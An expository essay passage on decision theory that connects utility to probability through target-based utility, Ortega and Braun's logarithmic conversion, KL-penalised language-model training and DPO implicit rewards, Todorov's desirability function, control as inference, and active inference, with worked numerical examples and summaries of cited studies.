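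Some theorists welcome this freedom because it can explain choices that expected utility can't. In Allais's lotteries, suppose that $2.5 million always meets the target and $0 never does. When the options are good, as in the first pair, let $1 million meet the target with probability 0.95. The sure million then succeeds with probability 0.95, more than the gamble's 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.9455. When the options are poor, as in the second pair, let $1 million meet the target with probability 0.85. The 0.11 chance of $1 million then succeeds with probability 0.0935, less than the 0.10 chance of $2.5 million. Both common choices therefore maximize the probability of meeting the target.

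Here the target falls as the lotteries improve, which Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare to hoping for the best and preparing for the worst. Bordley and LiCalzi, however, think people with promising prospects commonly raise their targets. Both habits are plausible, and a theory that allows either will fit many choices after the fact. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, treat expected utility as the special case in which the act and the benchmark are independent.

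### Is the target something the agent believes in?

Decision analysts have long called the answers to a standard gamble "preference probabilities" and distinguished them from ordinary probabilities because no observable event corresponds to them. Bordley and LiCalzi accept this reason but argue that it no longer applies once there is a target, because the corresponding event is that the result meets the target. Abbas and Matheson disagree, taking the scaled utility function to represent only preferences, separate from beliefs about what will happen. Abbas likewise requires that the utility of a prospect not depend on the probability of getting it.

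The dispute depends on whether there is a target to discover. A contractor may not know what strength of steel a client will accept. The contractor's utility for each strength is then partly a belief about the client, which a phone call could correct. If the client says that anything above a certain strength is acceptable, the contractor's utility function should become a single step. But somebody who prefers a sure $77 to the triangular lottery usually has no such fact to check. No evidence would show that the target was really $60, so an adviser who asked how likely each target was would be asking about the person's tastes.

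When the contractor maximizes the chance of satisfying the client, success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. The contractor is then maximizing P(G | A), the formula that Lewis's proof did not rule out, with G as the event that the result meets the target. Treating utility as the probability of meeting a target can turn all the utilities between 0 and 1 into probabilities, but the agent still has to want to meet the target, and the probabilities don't explain that desire.

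## Utility as the logarithm of a probability, from Ortega and Braun to language-model training

A target turns a utility of 0.7 into a probability of 0.7. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, proposed another conversion, in which a utility is the logarithm of the probability that a system does something. If a café customer orders coffee on most mornings and tea on a few, an observer might conclude that she likes coffee more, and use the frequencies to measure how much more.

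### Why the conversion has to be a logarithm

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then engineers at Cambridge, require three things of such a measure:

- Utility gains add. The gain from coffee and a croissant is the gain from coffee plus the gain from a croissant given that she is having coffee.
- The gain from something depends only on its probability.
- The more probable it is, the greater the gain.

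In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) define the gain from A given B as U(A and B) − U(B), so only differences in utility matter. A person's second coffee needn't be worth as much as the first, because its gain is conditional on their having already had one.

Suppose she has coffee with probability 0.5 and, when she does, adds a croissant with probability 0.2. She then has both with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probabilities multiply while the gains add, so the function *f* that converts a probability into a gain must satisfy f(0.5 × 0.2) = f(0.5) + f(0.2). Logarithms have this property. The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. In base 10, the logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1,000 is 3, and that of their product, 100,000, is 5.

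The proof that nothing else works is in Ortega and Braun (2010), *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. Since 1 × 1 = 1, f(1) must be zero, and smaller probabilities must have negative gains. Multiplying 0.5 by itself ten times gives slightly less than 0.001, which is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and nine times gives more. Therefore 10f(0.5) is less than 3f(0.1), 9f(0.5) is more, and f(0.5) lies between 3/10 and 3/9 of f(0.1). Higher powers narrow the range towards 0.30103, the ratio of the two logarithms. The same argument works for any other pair of probabilities, so the only solution is

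U = a log P + constant

where *a* is any positive number. The constant sets the zero of utility and *a* sets the unit.

Information theorists call −log P the information content of an event, or its surprise. With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit. An event with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions when yes and no are equally likely. Ortega and Braun's conversion assigns the highest utility to whatever would be least surprising for the system to do.

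The second requirement is questionable because it rules out habit, ignorance and error as reasons for doing something often. It implies that a smoker who keeps failing to quit must value smoking highly. The conversion also treats events differently from Jeffrey's theory. If the customer orders coffee with probability 0.5 and tea with probability 0.25, she orders one or the other with probability 0.75. The logarithm of 0.75 is higher than that of 0.5 or 0.25, so "coffee or tea" has a higher utility than coffee alone. Jeffrey's averaging rule would put it between the utilities of coffee and tea. The logarithm can therefore serve as a utility for single states, but for a set of states it isn't an expected utility.

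### The exponential choice rule

Most systems already produce some outputs more often than others before anyone gives them a goal. Suppose a delivery company's chat assistant answers "Where is my parcel?" evasively with probability 0.5, correctly but tersely with probability 0.3, and helpfully with probability 0.2. These probabilities are its reference distribution, R. The company assigns the three replies utilities of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. An assistant that maximized expected utility would always give the helpful reply.

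Ortega and Braun were interested in agents for which finding the best option is costly, such as a saver who could go on reading about investments forever. They took their measure of the cost from physics. Squeezing a gas into a fraction *p* of its original volume takes work proportional to −log p, and they treat narrowing down a set of options in the same way. The cost of moving from the reference distribution R to a new distribution P is then proportional to the KL divergence,

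KL(P‖R) = Σ P(s) log(P(s) / R(s))

which is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging P and R usually changes it.

The agent maximizes expected utility minus this cost:

Σ P(s)U(s) − b KL(P‖R)

Here *b* is the price of departing from the reference distribution, and the logarithms are natural ones, whose base is *e*, about 2.718. At the best P, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works this out with calculus. The quantity U(s) − b log(P(s) / R(s)) must be the same for every state, and rearranging gives

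P(s) = R(s) exp(U(s)/b) / Z

where exp(x) means *e* to the power *x*, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the assistant, with b = 1:

| | Evasive | Terse | Helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| exp(U) | 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | |
| Reference × exp(U) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 | 2.79 |
| New probability | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1 |

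The new distribution raises expected utility from 0.7 to 1.35, with a penalty of 0.32 for departing from the reference, so its net score is 1.03. Keeping the reference distribution would score 0.7. Always giving the helpful reply would score 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, because it departs so far from the reference. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows without calculus that no distribution scores higher than the new one. The score of any distribution equals *b* log *Z*, here 1.03, minus *b* times its KL divergence from the new distribution, so only the new distribution scores 1.03.

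The rule can also be used to recover utilities from probabilities. Dividing the assistant's new probabilities by its reference probabilities gives 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645, whose logarithms are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These rise in steps of 1, as the original utilities did, but each is lower than the original by log Z, so the zero point is lost. If the three reference probabilities had been equal, the new probabilities alone would have been enough, and the formula would reduce to U = b log P + constant. Because they were unequal, each utility is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, plus a constant, and can't be recovered from the new probabilities alone.

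As *b* approaches zero, the assistant gives the helpful reply almost every time, and as *b* grows, the probabilities of its replies move back toward their reference probabilities. A reply with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its utility.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and notes that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Other researchers have applied it to whole sequences of states for planning.

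### Reward in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward function to their choices by assuming that

P(a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

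where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. If the first reply's reward is higher by 1, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the model to maximize its expected reward minus *b* times its KL divergence from the model they started with. This is the chat assistant's problem again, with rewards as utilities and the starting model as the reference distribution. The best possible result is therefore the exponential rule, applied separately to each prompt.

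Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be true even if the reward perfectly captured what people want. Researchers had already seen reward training make models repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarization and storytelling.

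Korbak and colleagues read the exponential rule as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior distribution, exp(r/b) is the strength of the evidence for each reply, and the trained model approximates the posterior. For example, an editor could read the original assistant's drafts and pass each with probability exp(U − 2), which is 0.135 for an evasive draft, 0.368 for a terse one and 1 for a helpful one. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 68 evasive, 110 terse and 200 helpful ones would pass. They make up 18%, 29% and 53% of the total that pass, the same as the new probabilities in the table. The trained assistant's replies therefore have the same distribution as the original assistant's passed drafts. Utility here is the logarithm of a draft's chance of being good enough to pass, plus a constant, whereas on the target reading it was the chance itself.

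In this reading, *b* determines how strong the evidence is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update and a very weak one as treating the reward as absolute truth. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it, such as training or filtering drafts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for "black-box" agents.

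The exponential rule gives exactly the distribution that the training objective favours, but training may not reach it, so the rule is only a rough guide to the resulting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As *b* shrinks, the rule's distribution approaches that of the starting model with the invalid outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged. But a network may be unable to represent that distribution, and a small *b* can then push it towards producing ever fewer of the valid outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such narrowing to maximising expected reward itself, which the KL penalty counteracts only if developers tune it carefully. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often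 changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence.

### The trained model as a reward function

Rafailov and colleagues turned the rule round to avoid the separate reward function. Solving it for the reward gives

r = b log(P / R) + b log Z

where P is the trained model's probability for a reply and R the starting model's. Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The formula for people's choices can then use the model's own probabilities in place of rewards, and developers can train the model on the comparisons directly. This is direct preference optimization, and b log(P / R) is the model's implicit reward. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that it worked at least as well as the existing methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The implicit reward leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, so it can't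 show whether a reply to one question is better than a reply to another.

Some later researchers have found the implicit reward useful as a measurement. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the difference between two replies' implicit rewards to choose training data, and cites as an advantage that this reward always stays consistent with the model. This is true by definition, since the reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities. But the reward depends on how much those probabilities have changed, so a reply can have a high reward and still be improbable.

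The chat assistant is an example of this if *b* is 4 instead of 1. Its probabilities become about 0.41 for the evasive reply, 0.32 for the terse one and 0.27 for the helpful one. The implicit rewards are −0.78, 0.22 and 1.22, which rank the replies correctly, but the assistant still gives the worst reply most often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this happens when the starting model favours the worse reply so strongly that the difference in reward, divided by *b*, can't outweigh that preference. They conclude that direct preference optimization is equivalent to the older method only when this doesn't happen.

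That conclusion needs some care, because the older method has the same optimum in the assistant's case, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For the older method, they see this optimum as a proper compromise between reward and penalty, whereas direct training can also stall before reaching it as its corrections weaken. Their remedy adds a term that favours raising the preferred reply's absolute probability. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it raised the win rate on one test of conversational skill from 28.9% to 32.6%.

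In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues found a wider gap between reward and behaviour. They trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but when asked to write a route, the model never produced a correct one. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion, the reply's implicit reward rises by b log 3, but the model will still almost never produce it.

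Razin and colleagues also compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a model computes from its internal representation of the whole reply. They trained both kinds to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, while the implicit reward picked the right reply only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The probabilities of different wordings compete, so training that makes "I agree" more likely can make another way of agreeing less likely. Results on larger sets of comparisons were more mixed:

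| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward, % correct | Implicit reward, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

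The implicit reward's performance dropped most when the wording changed, but it did better than the explicit reward when a model trained on chat judged mathematics and code. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

The logarithm of the ratio can be informative even when neither model was trained from the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the Llama and Gemma model families. It calculates implicit rewards from the differences between their log probabilities, and these rewards show the same value biases as the reward models built on each family.

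### Utility maximization as compression

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, used the logarithm to restate expected utility theory. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), he imagines a code that describes states of the world in bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter *e*. The best code for a model M describes a state s in −log₂ M(s) bits, where M(s) is the probability that M gives to s. If a house is probable under the model, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

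We can turn any utility function over a finite set of states into such a model by making M(s) proportional to exp(cU(s)), where *c* is any positive number. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with c = 1 give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and descriptions of 3.47, 2.03 and 0.59 bits. A guaranteed utility of 1 takes 2.03 bits to describe, and an even chance of 0 or 2 takes the same number on average. An agent that minimizes the expected number of bits ranks all lotteries the same way an expected-utility maximizer does.

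The conversion can fail when there are infinitely many states, even if the utilities have an upper limit. Ortega and Braun incorrectly stated in 2009 that such a limit is sufficient for any countable set of states. In Wentworth's example, every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, so the exponentials add up to infinity and can't be scaled to sum to 1. He keeps the unscaled numbers and uses only the differences in description length.

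The expected number of bits is the entropy of the actual distribution over outcomes plus that distribution's KL divergence from M. Wentworth concludes that a utility maximizer tries to make the world predictable and to make it resemble M. When the agent can't affect the entropy, only the resemblance matters. When it can, it shouldn't copy M. Copying the model above would give the worst state a probability of 0.09 and take 1.20 bits on average, while guaranteeing the best state would take 0.59.

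A reader replied that compression is a misleading description of some goals. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone dislikes a random quarter of them. Specifying one of the states they like takes 99.58 bits, only slightly fewer than the 100 needed to specify any state. This is a good objection to the picture of an agent moving the world into a small set of states, but it doesn't affect the mathematics, because a large *c* can make the descriptions of the disliked states arbitrarily long.

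### Behaviour, aims and beliefs

Wentworth's agent needs two distributions, one for its beliefs about what each act would bring about and another, M, for its aims. He describes M as a deliberately "wrong" model, because the agent doesn't expect the world to match it already. Another reader, AlexMennen, noted that the conversion therefore differs from Bolker's result about Jeffrey's theory, where the second quantity is the product of an event's probability and its utility. M depends only on the utilities, so the agent can change its beliefs without changing M.

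Ortega and Braun use one probability distribution for both a system's outputs and its inputs. They call the probabilities of outputs "propensities" and those of inputs "plausibilities". Their argument that what is more probable is more desirable fits only the propensities, since being sure of frost tonight doesn't make a farmer want it. Yet their 2009 definition of reward also covers inputs, so an agent watching a coin that lands heads 90% of the time receives more reward as its predictions improve, whichever side it prefers.

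The distinction is easy to overlook in language models because their starting distribution comes from learning to predict text. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should capture how common the misconception is without repeating it in half of its answers. Training can lower the probability that the model asserts it from 0.5 to nearly zero, with no new evidence about how many people believe it. Likewise, the "evidence" in the Bayesian reading specifies which replies the developers want.

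### Doubling the utilities

Multiplying all utilities by 2 changes no choice under expected utility theory, but it does change the assistant's behaviour under the exponential rule. With utilities of 0, 2 and 4 and *b* still at 1, the assistant's probabilities become about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Doubling *b* as well restores the original 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, because the rule depends only on U/b. Adding the same constant to every utility still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

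The unit of reward is also meaningful in human feedback, because it depends on how consistently people choose. A difference of 1 implies that 73% of people prefer the better reply, and a difference of 2 implies 88%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent always takes the better option, however small the difference, so its choices don't determine a unit. Wentworth's agent does the same, which is why *c* can be any positive number. Utilities have a fixed unit only when the distribution they produce describes how often something happens.

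Ortega and Braun also apply the rule to an agent's surroundings, with a negative *b* for an environment that works against the agent. If that *b* is −1, an act is worth

−log Σ P(s | a) exp(−U(s))

This makes the agent cautious, since it gives bad states more weight than their probabilities alone would. The delivery robot takes the fast route, which is worth 0.70, over the slow route, which is worth 0.68. If we double its utilities to 2, 1.4 and 0, the fast route is worth 1.18 and the slow route 1.30, so the robot switches to the slow route.

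## Planning as inference: Todorov's desirability function and active inference

The chat assistant made only one choice, but a robot crossing a town has to choose at every corner, and how good a corner is depends on the choices still to come. Engineers summarize those later choices in the cost-to-go, which is the total cost an agent should expect from a state onwards if it acts as well as possible. The cost-to-go is usually laborious to calculate, because it depends on the best act in that state, which depends in turn on the costs-to-go of the states each act might lead to. A computer therefore normally has to search through all the acts in every state.

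### Todorov's desirability function

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, described a class of problems that need no search. The agent sets the probabilities of the next state directly instead of picking from a list of actions. It starts from the uncontrolled probabilities, which describe how the system would move if left alone. In each state *s* it incurs a cost c(s) for being there, plus the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from the uncontrolled ones. It can't give any probability to a move that the uncontrolled system could never make, so it can't jump straight to its goal.

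At each step this is the chat assistant's problem again. The uncontrolled motion is the reference distribution, and the utility of each next state is minus its cost-to-go. The assistant's best possible score was log Z (with *b* at 1), so the cost-to-go v(s) must satisfy

v(s) = c(s) − log Σ P(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′))

where P(s′ | s) is the uncontrolled probability of moving from *s* to *s′*. Todorov defined the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which turns the equation into

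z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ P(s′ | s) z(s′)

The desirability of a state is therefore the average desirability of the states the system would move to without control, reduced by the state's own cost. To find the best control, we multiply each uncontrolled transition probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a robot at the start would, without control, roll into the goal or a pit with equal probability. The pit has a state cost of 3, and the start and the goal have a state cost of 0. The goal's desirability is exp(0) = 1, and the pit's is exp(−3), or about 0.050. The start's desirability is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.050 = 0.525, and under the best control the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.5 / 0.525, or about 0.95.

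| Control | Chance of the goal | Expected cost of the pit | Cost of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Best | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The best total, 0.64, is −log 0.525. Removing the last 5% of the risk would cost more than it saves.

The same calculation can continue backwards. Suppose the robot begins at a gate before the start. Without control, it would roll with equal chance to the start or to a back road that always leads to the goal but costs 1. The start's desirability is 0.525 and the back road's is exp(−1), or 0.368, so the gate's is 0.5 × 0.525 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.446. At the gate, the best control sends the robot to the start with probability 0.59. The computer doesn't have to list the routes, because the start's desirability already takes account of the pit.

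These equations are linear in *z*, so computers can solve them quickly. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method found the shortest path from every router to a given destination about five times as fast as a standard method, and rounding its answers down gave the exact lengths. Solutions can also be combined. If the desirabilities of the final states in a new task are a weighted sum of those in old tasks, the desirabilities of all the earlier states are the same weighted sum. As with the assistant's replies, an observer who knows the reference distribution can also use the rule in reverse to infer costs from behaviour.

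The main restriction is that the agent must be able to influence every chance event that affects it. A robot can reduce its chance of falling into the pit, but not the chance of rain. Todorov acknowledged that his framework can't model disturbances that are outside the agent's control.

### The same recursion in estimation

Statisticians use a hidden Markov model for a system whose state they can't see, such as an infection that a doctor follows through daily temperature readings. The state changes at random from day to day, and each state gives each reading a certain probability. To work out what the readings reveal about the infection, a computer calculates r(s), the probability of today's and all later readings if the state today is *s*. It works backwards from the last day:

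r(s) = P(reading | s) Σ P(s′ | s) r(s′)

This is the equation for desirability, with the probability of the reading in place of exp(−c(s)). Todorov proved in a 2008 conference paper, *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, that the two problems have the same solution, up to a constant factor, whenever these quantities match.

The robot's problem can therefore be restated as one of inference from evidence. Suppose a "success" signal appears with probability exp(−cost), which is 1 at the goal and 0.050 in the pit. If the robot rolls freely from the start, the signal has a probability of 0.525, which is the desirability of the start. If the signal appears, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 / 0.525 = 0.95 that the robot is at the goal. The best controller moves the robot according to these probabilities conditioned on the signal, so the robot reaches the goal with probability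 0.95.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman noticed a similar match about fifty years earlier, for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Todorov showed that Kalman's version doesn't extend beyond that case and replaced it with one that does. Every estimation problem of this kind corresponds to a control problem, but most control problems don't correspond to an estimation problem because their costs don't have the required form.

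Neuroscientists have also used the equation. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses it to model how a brain might store, once, how close every state is to every other under its default behaviour. A simple one-layer network could then find the values of all the states for any new set of rewards.

### Control as inference and its optimism

In most planning problems, the agent chooses from a list of acts, and the environment determines what follows. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account of how to treat these problems as inference too. Each step is given an imaginary variable for whether it was "optimal", which is true with probability exp(*r*), where *r* is the reward for the state and act. (Rewards must be zero or less so that this probability is at most 1, and subtracting the highest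 reward from all of them ensures that.) The agent supposes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer which acts it is likely to have taken.

The probability of a whole course of events, given success throughout, is then proportional to its ordinary probability times exp(total reward). This works well if each act has only one possible result. The resulting behaviour then maximizes expected reward plus entropy, so the agent keeps some variety among acts that are nearly equally good.

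The method can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can go round a frozen pond, for a utility of −1, or cross it. If it crosses, the ice holds with probability 0.5, for a utility of 0. Otherwise the robot falls through, for a utility of −10.

| | Round | Across |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −1 | −5 |
| Probability of "success" | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Logarithm of that probability | −1 | −0.69 |

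If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two routes and conditions on success, it will cross with probability 0.58. Making the fall a hundred times worse would lower the expected utility of crossing to −500 but leave the logarithm at −0.69, because the value of crossing can't drop below the logarithm of the probability that the ice holds.

The mistake is in the robot's beliefs. If it crossed and succeeded, the ice almost certainly held, so conditioning on success raises the probability of firm ice from 0.5 to more than 0.9999. Levine describes the agent as assuming that it has some control over the world's behaviour and using that control to remove the disasters. In Todorov's problems the agent does have that control and is penalised for using it, but the robot can't affect the ice. Its formula is the optimistic counterpart of the cautious one that Ortega and Braun proposed for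 hostile surroundings.

Levine fixes this by letting success change the agent's probabilities for its own acts, but not for what follows from them. The value of an act is then its reward plus the ordinary average value of the next state. Crossing is worth −5 again, and the robot crosses with probability exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−1)), or about 0.02. Levine shows that this is a recognized kind of approximate inference, which looks for the distribution closest to the optimistic one among those that leave the world's behaviour unchanged. He concedes that departing from plain conditioning is a little unsatisfying.

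Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the usual types are adequate only where chance plays a small part. Their version has a risk parameter *λ* and values an act at (1/λ) log Σ P(s | a) exp(λU(s)). Crossing the pond is worth −0.69 when *λ* is 1 and −3.8 when *λ* is 0.1, and its value approaches the expected utility, −5, as *λ* approaches zero. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) removes the imaginary variables. It infers a distribution over complete policies based on each policy's expected return, so the averaging over chance happens before the inference and the inference can't distort it.

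None of these repairs gives the agent a reason to gather information. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which criticizes Levine's framing, describes reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control an unknown system. When the system is unknown, a robot might do well to test the ice before choosing a route.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of how living things perceive and act, and engineers have since built artificial agents on it. The theory holds that an agent has a probabilistic model of its observations and tries to keep its surprise (−log P under that model) low. The early paper *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* says that "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises." Surprise is hard to calculate, so the agent minimizes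 free energy, which is never less than the surprise. It can do this either by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes or by acting so that it observes what its model predicts.

Active inference represents preferences as probabilities. A person whose model assigns a high probability to a body temperature of 37°C will be surprised by 35°C and put on a coat. The agent has a preference distribution C over observations, and the logarithm of C(o) serves as the utility of observation *o*. This is Ortega and Braun's conversion between probability and utility, except that C describes what the agent aims to observe rather than how often it does something.

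To choose a plan, the agent has to consider observations it hasn't made yet, so it minimizes the expected free energy:

G(plan) = −Σ P(o | plan) log C(o) − expected information gain

The first part is low when the plan will probably lead to preferred observations. The second part rewards the agent for learning about hidden states. This gain is the average KL divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before. Finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true yields a gain of log 2, or about 0.69. The robot that tests the ice would receive this gain even before it used the result.

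The same quantity is also the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the KL divergence of the observations the agent expects under the plan from those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden states.

### Mazes and games

The T-maze is the usual demonstration. A reward is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and a cue away from both arms shows which. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, compared agents with and without information-seeking terms in this maze and two harder environments.

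In the Reactivity Maze, the right destination is again uncertain, and a dial sets how reliably the agent's moves work. An agent can reach the best reward, 1, only by keeping the dial at its highest setting, reading a cue and adapting its moves to where it is. It can also settle for a safe reward of 0.33. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. These are the success rates, in percent, over 200 runs in each of the first two environments and 100 in the third:

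| | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning on the preferences | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditioning corrected for chance | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| With information-seeking terms | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | 100 | 61 | – |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | – |

In the T-maze, the agents without information-seeking terms never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time, while every other agent visited the cue in every run. The fourth method did worse in the Reactivity Maze because it evaluates complete sequences of moves fixed in advance, and so undervalues a cue that it could react to later. Sophisticated inference largely avoids this problem by planning for how the agent's beliefs will change. Existing software for these last two methods must list every state and observation, which is impossible in DoorKey.

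The T-maze result is weaker evidence for information-seeking terms than it looks. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can compare "go left", which succeeds with probability 0.5, with "read the cue and go where it points", which always succeeds. It would choose the second without any bonus for information. The two agents that failed could not account for the benefit of reacting to the cue. In DoorKey, where the agent sees the key and door as it moves, the extra terms did not change the success rate and increased the average number of steps from 27 to about 31.

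*AXIOM* (2025) describes an active-inference agent that learns to play simple video games from pixels. It models the objects in the game and how they move, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility plus information gain. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. In six games, AXIOM's average score was higher than those of two strong reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. It matched the better one in two games and was lower than both in the other two. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million.

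The information gain contributed little to this success. In eight of the ten games, AXIOM's average score was higher without it, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

| Game | AXIOM | Without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
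| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

*AXIOM* explains that the term sometimes sends the agent to states that are informative but carry penalties. The agent's advantage over the other systems seems to come mostly from assumptions about objects that its designers built in by hand. BBF and DreamerV3 also improved after 10,000 steps in the games where they had learned almost nothing by then. The results support active inference as a way of learning quickly in small, orderly environments, but nobody has yet shown that the same agent can handle the complicated control tasks on which researchers usually test reinforcement learning.

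### How far it agrees with maximizing reward

Expected free energy can rank plans in a way that no expected utility can. Suppose an agent's preference distribution gives coffee 0.8 and tea 0.2, and the agent can see everything that matters, so there is no ambiguity. Its expected free energy is then the KL divergence of its predicted distribution over drinks from its preference distribution. A plan that guarantees coffee scores −log 0.8 = 0.22, and one that guarantees tea scores 1.61. A plan that gives coffee with probability 0.8 and tea otherwise scores 0, the lowest and best possible score. So the agent prefers this gamble to guaranteed coffee, even though it prefers coffee to tea.

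Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition rules this out, because a mixture of two drinks can't be better than both of them. Wentworth's agent minimizes only the average description length, so it would choose the certain coffee. The active-inference agent, however, also gains information from seeing which drink arrives.

The difference shrinks as preferences get stronger. If we multiply the logarithms of the preferences by 5, the ratio of coffee to tea rises from 4 to 1,024, and the ideal gamble gives coffee 99.9% of the time. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows when the two approaches choose the same acts. Standard active inference can maximize reward when planning one step ahead but generally not over longer horizons, while sophisticated inference can do so over any finite number of steps. This fits the results in the Reactivity Maze, where an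 agent that evaluated fixed plans often missed the reward.

With moderate preferences, the information gain can also make an agent give up utility for knowledge it will never use. Suppose a coin is lying in the next room, and nothing depends on which side is up. If looking lowers utility by 0.5, an expected-utility maximizer won't look, but an active-inference agent will, because the information gain is 0.69. This may be a fair model of curiosity, but a machine built for a task needs a limit on which information counts as a gain.

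### The dark room

The "dark-room problem" is the question of why living things, if they try to avoid surprise, don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed it in an article written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since raised the same objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, gives the usual reply that surprise depends on the agent's own model, and models differ between species and individuals.

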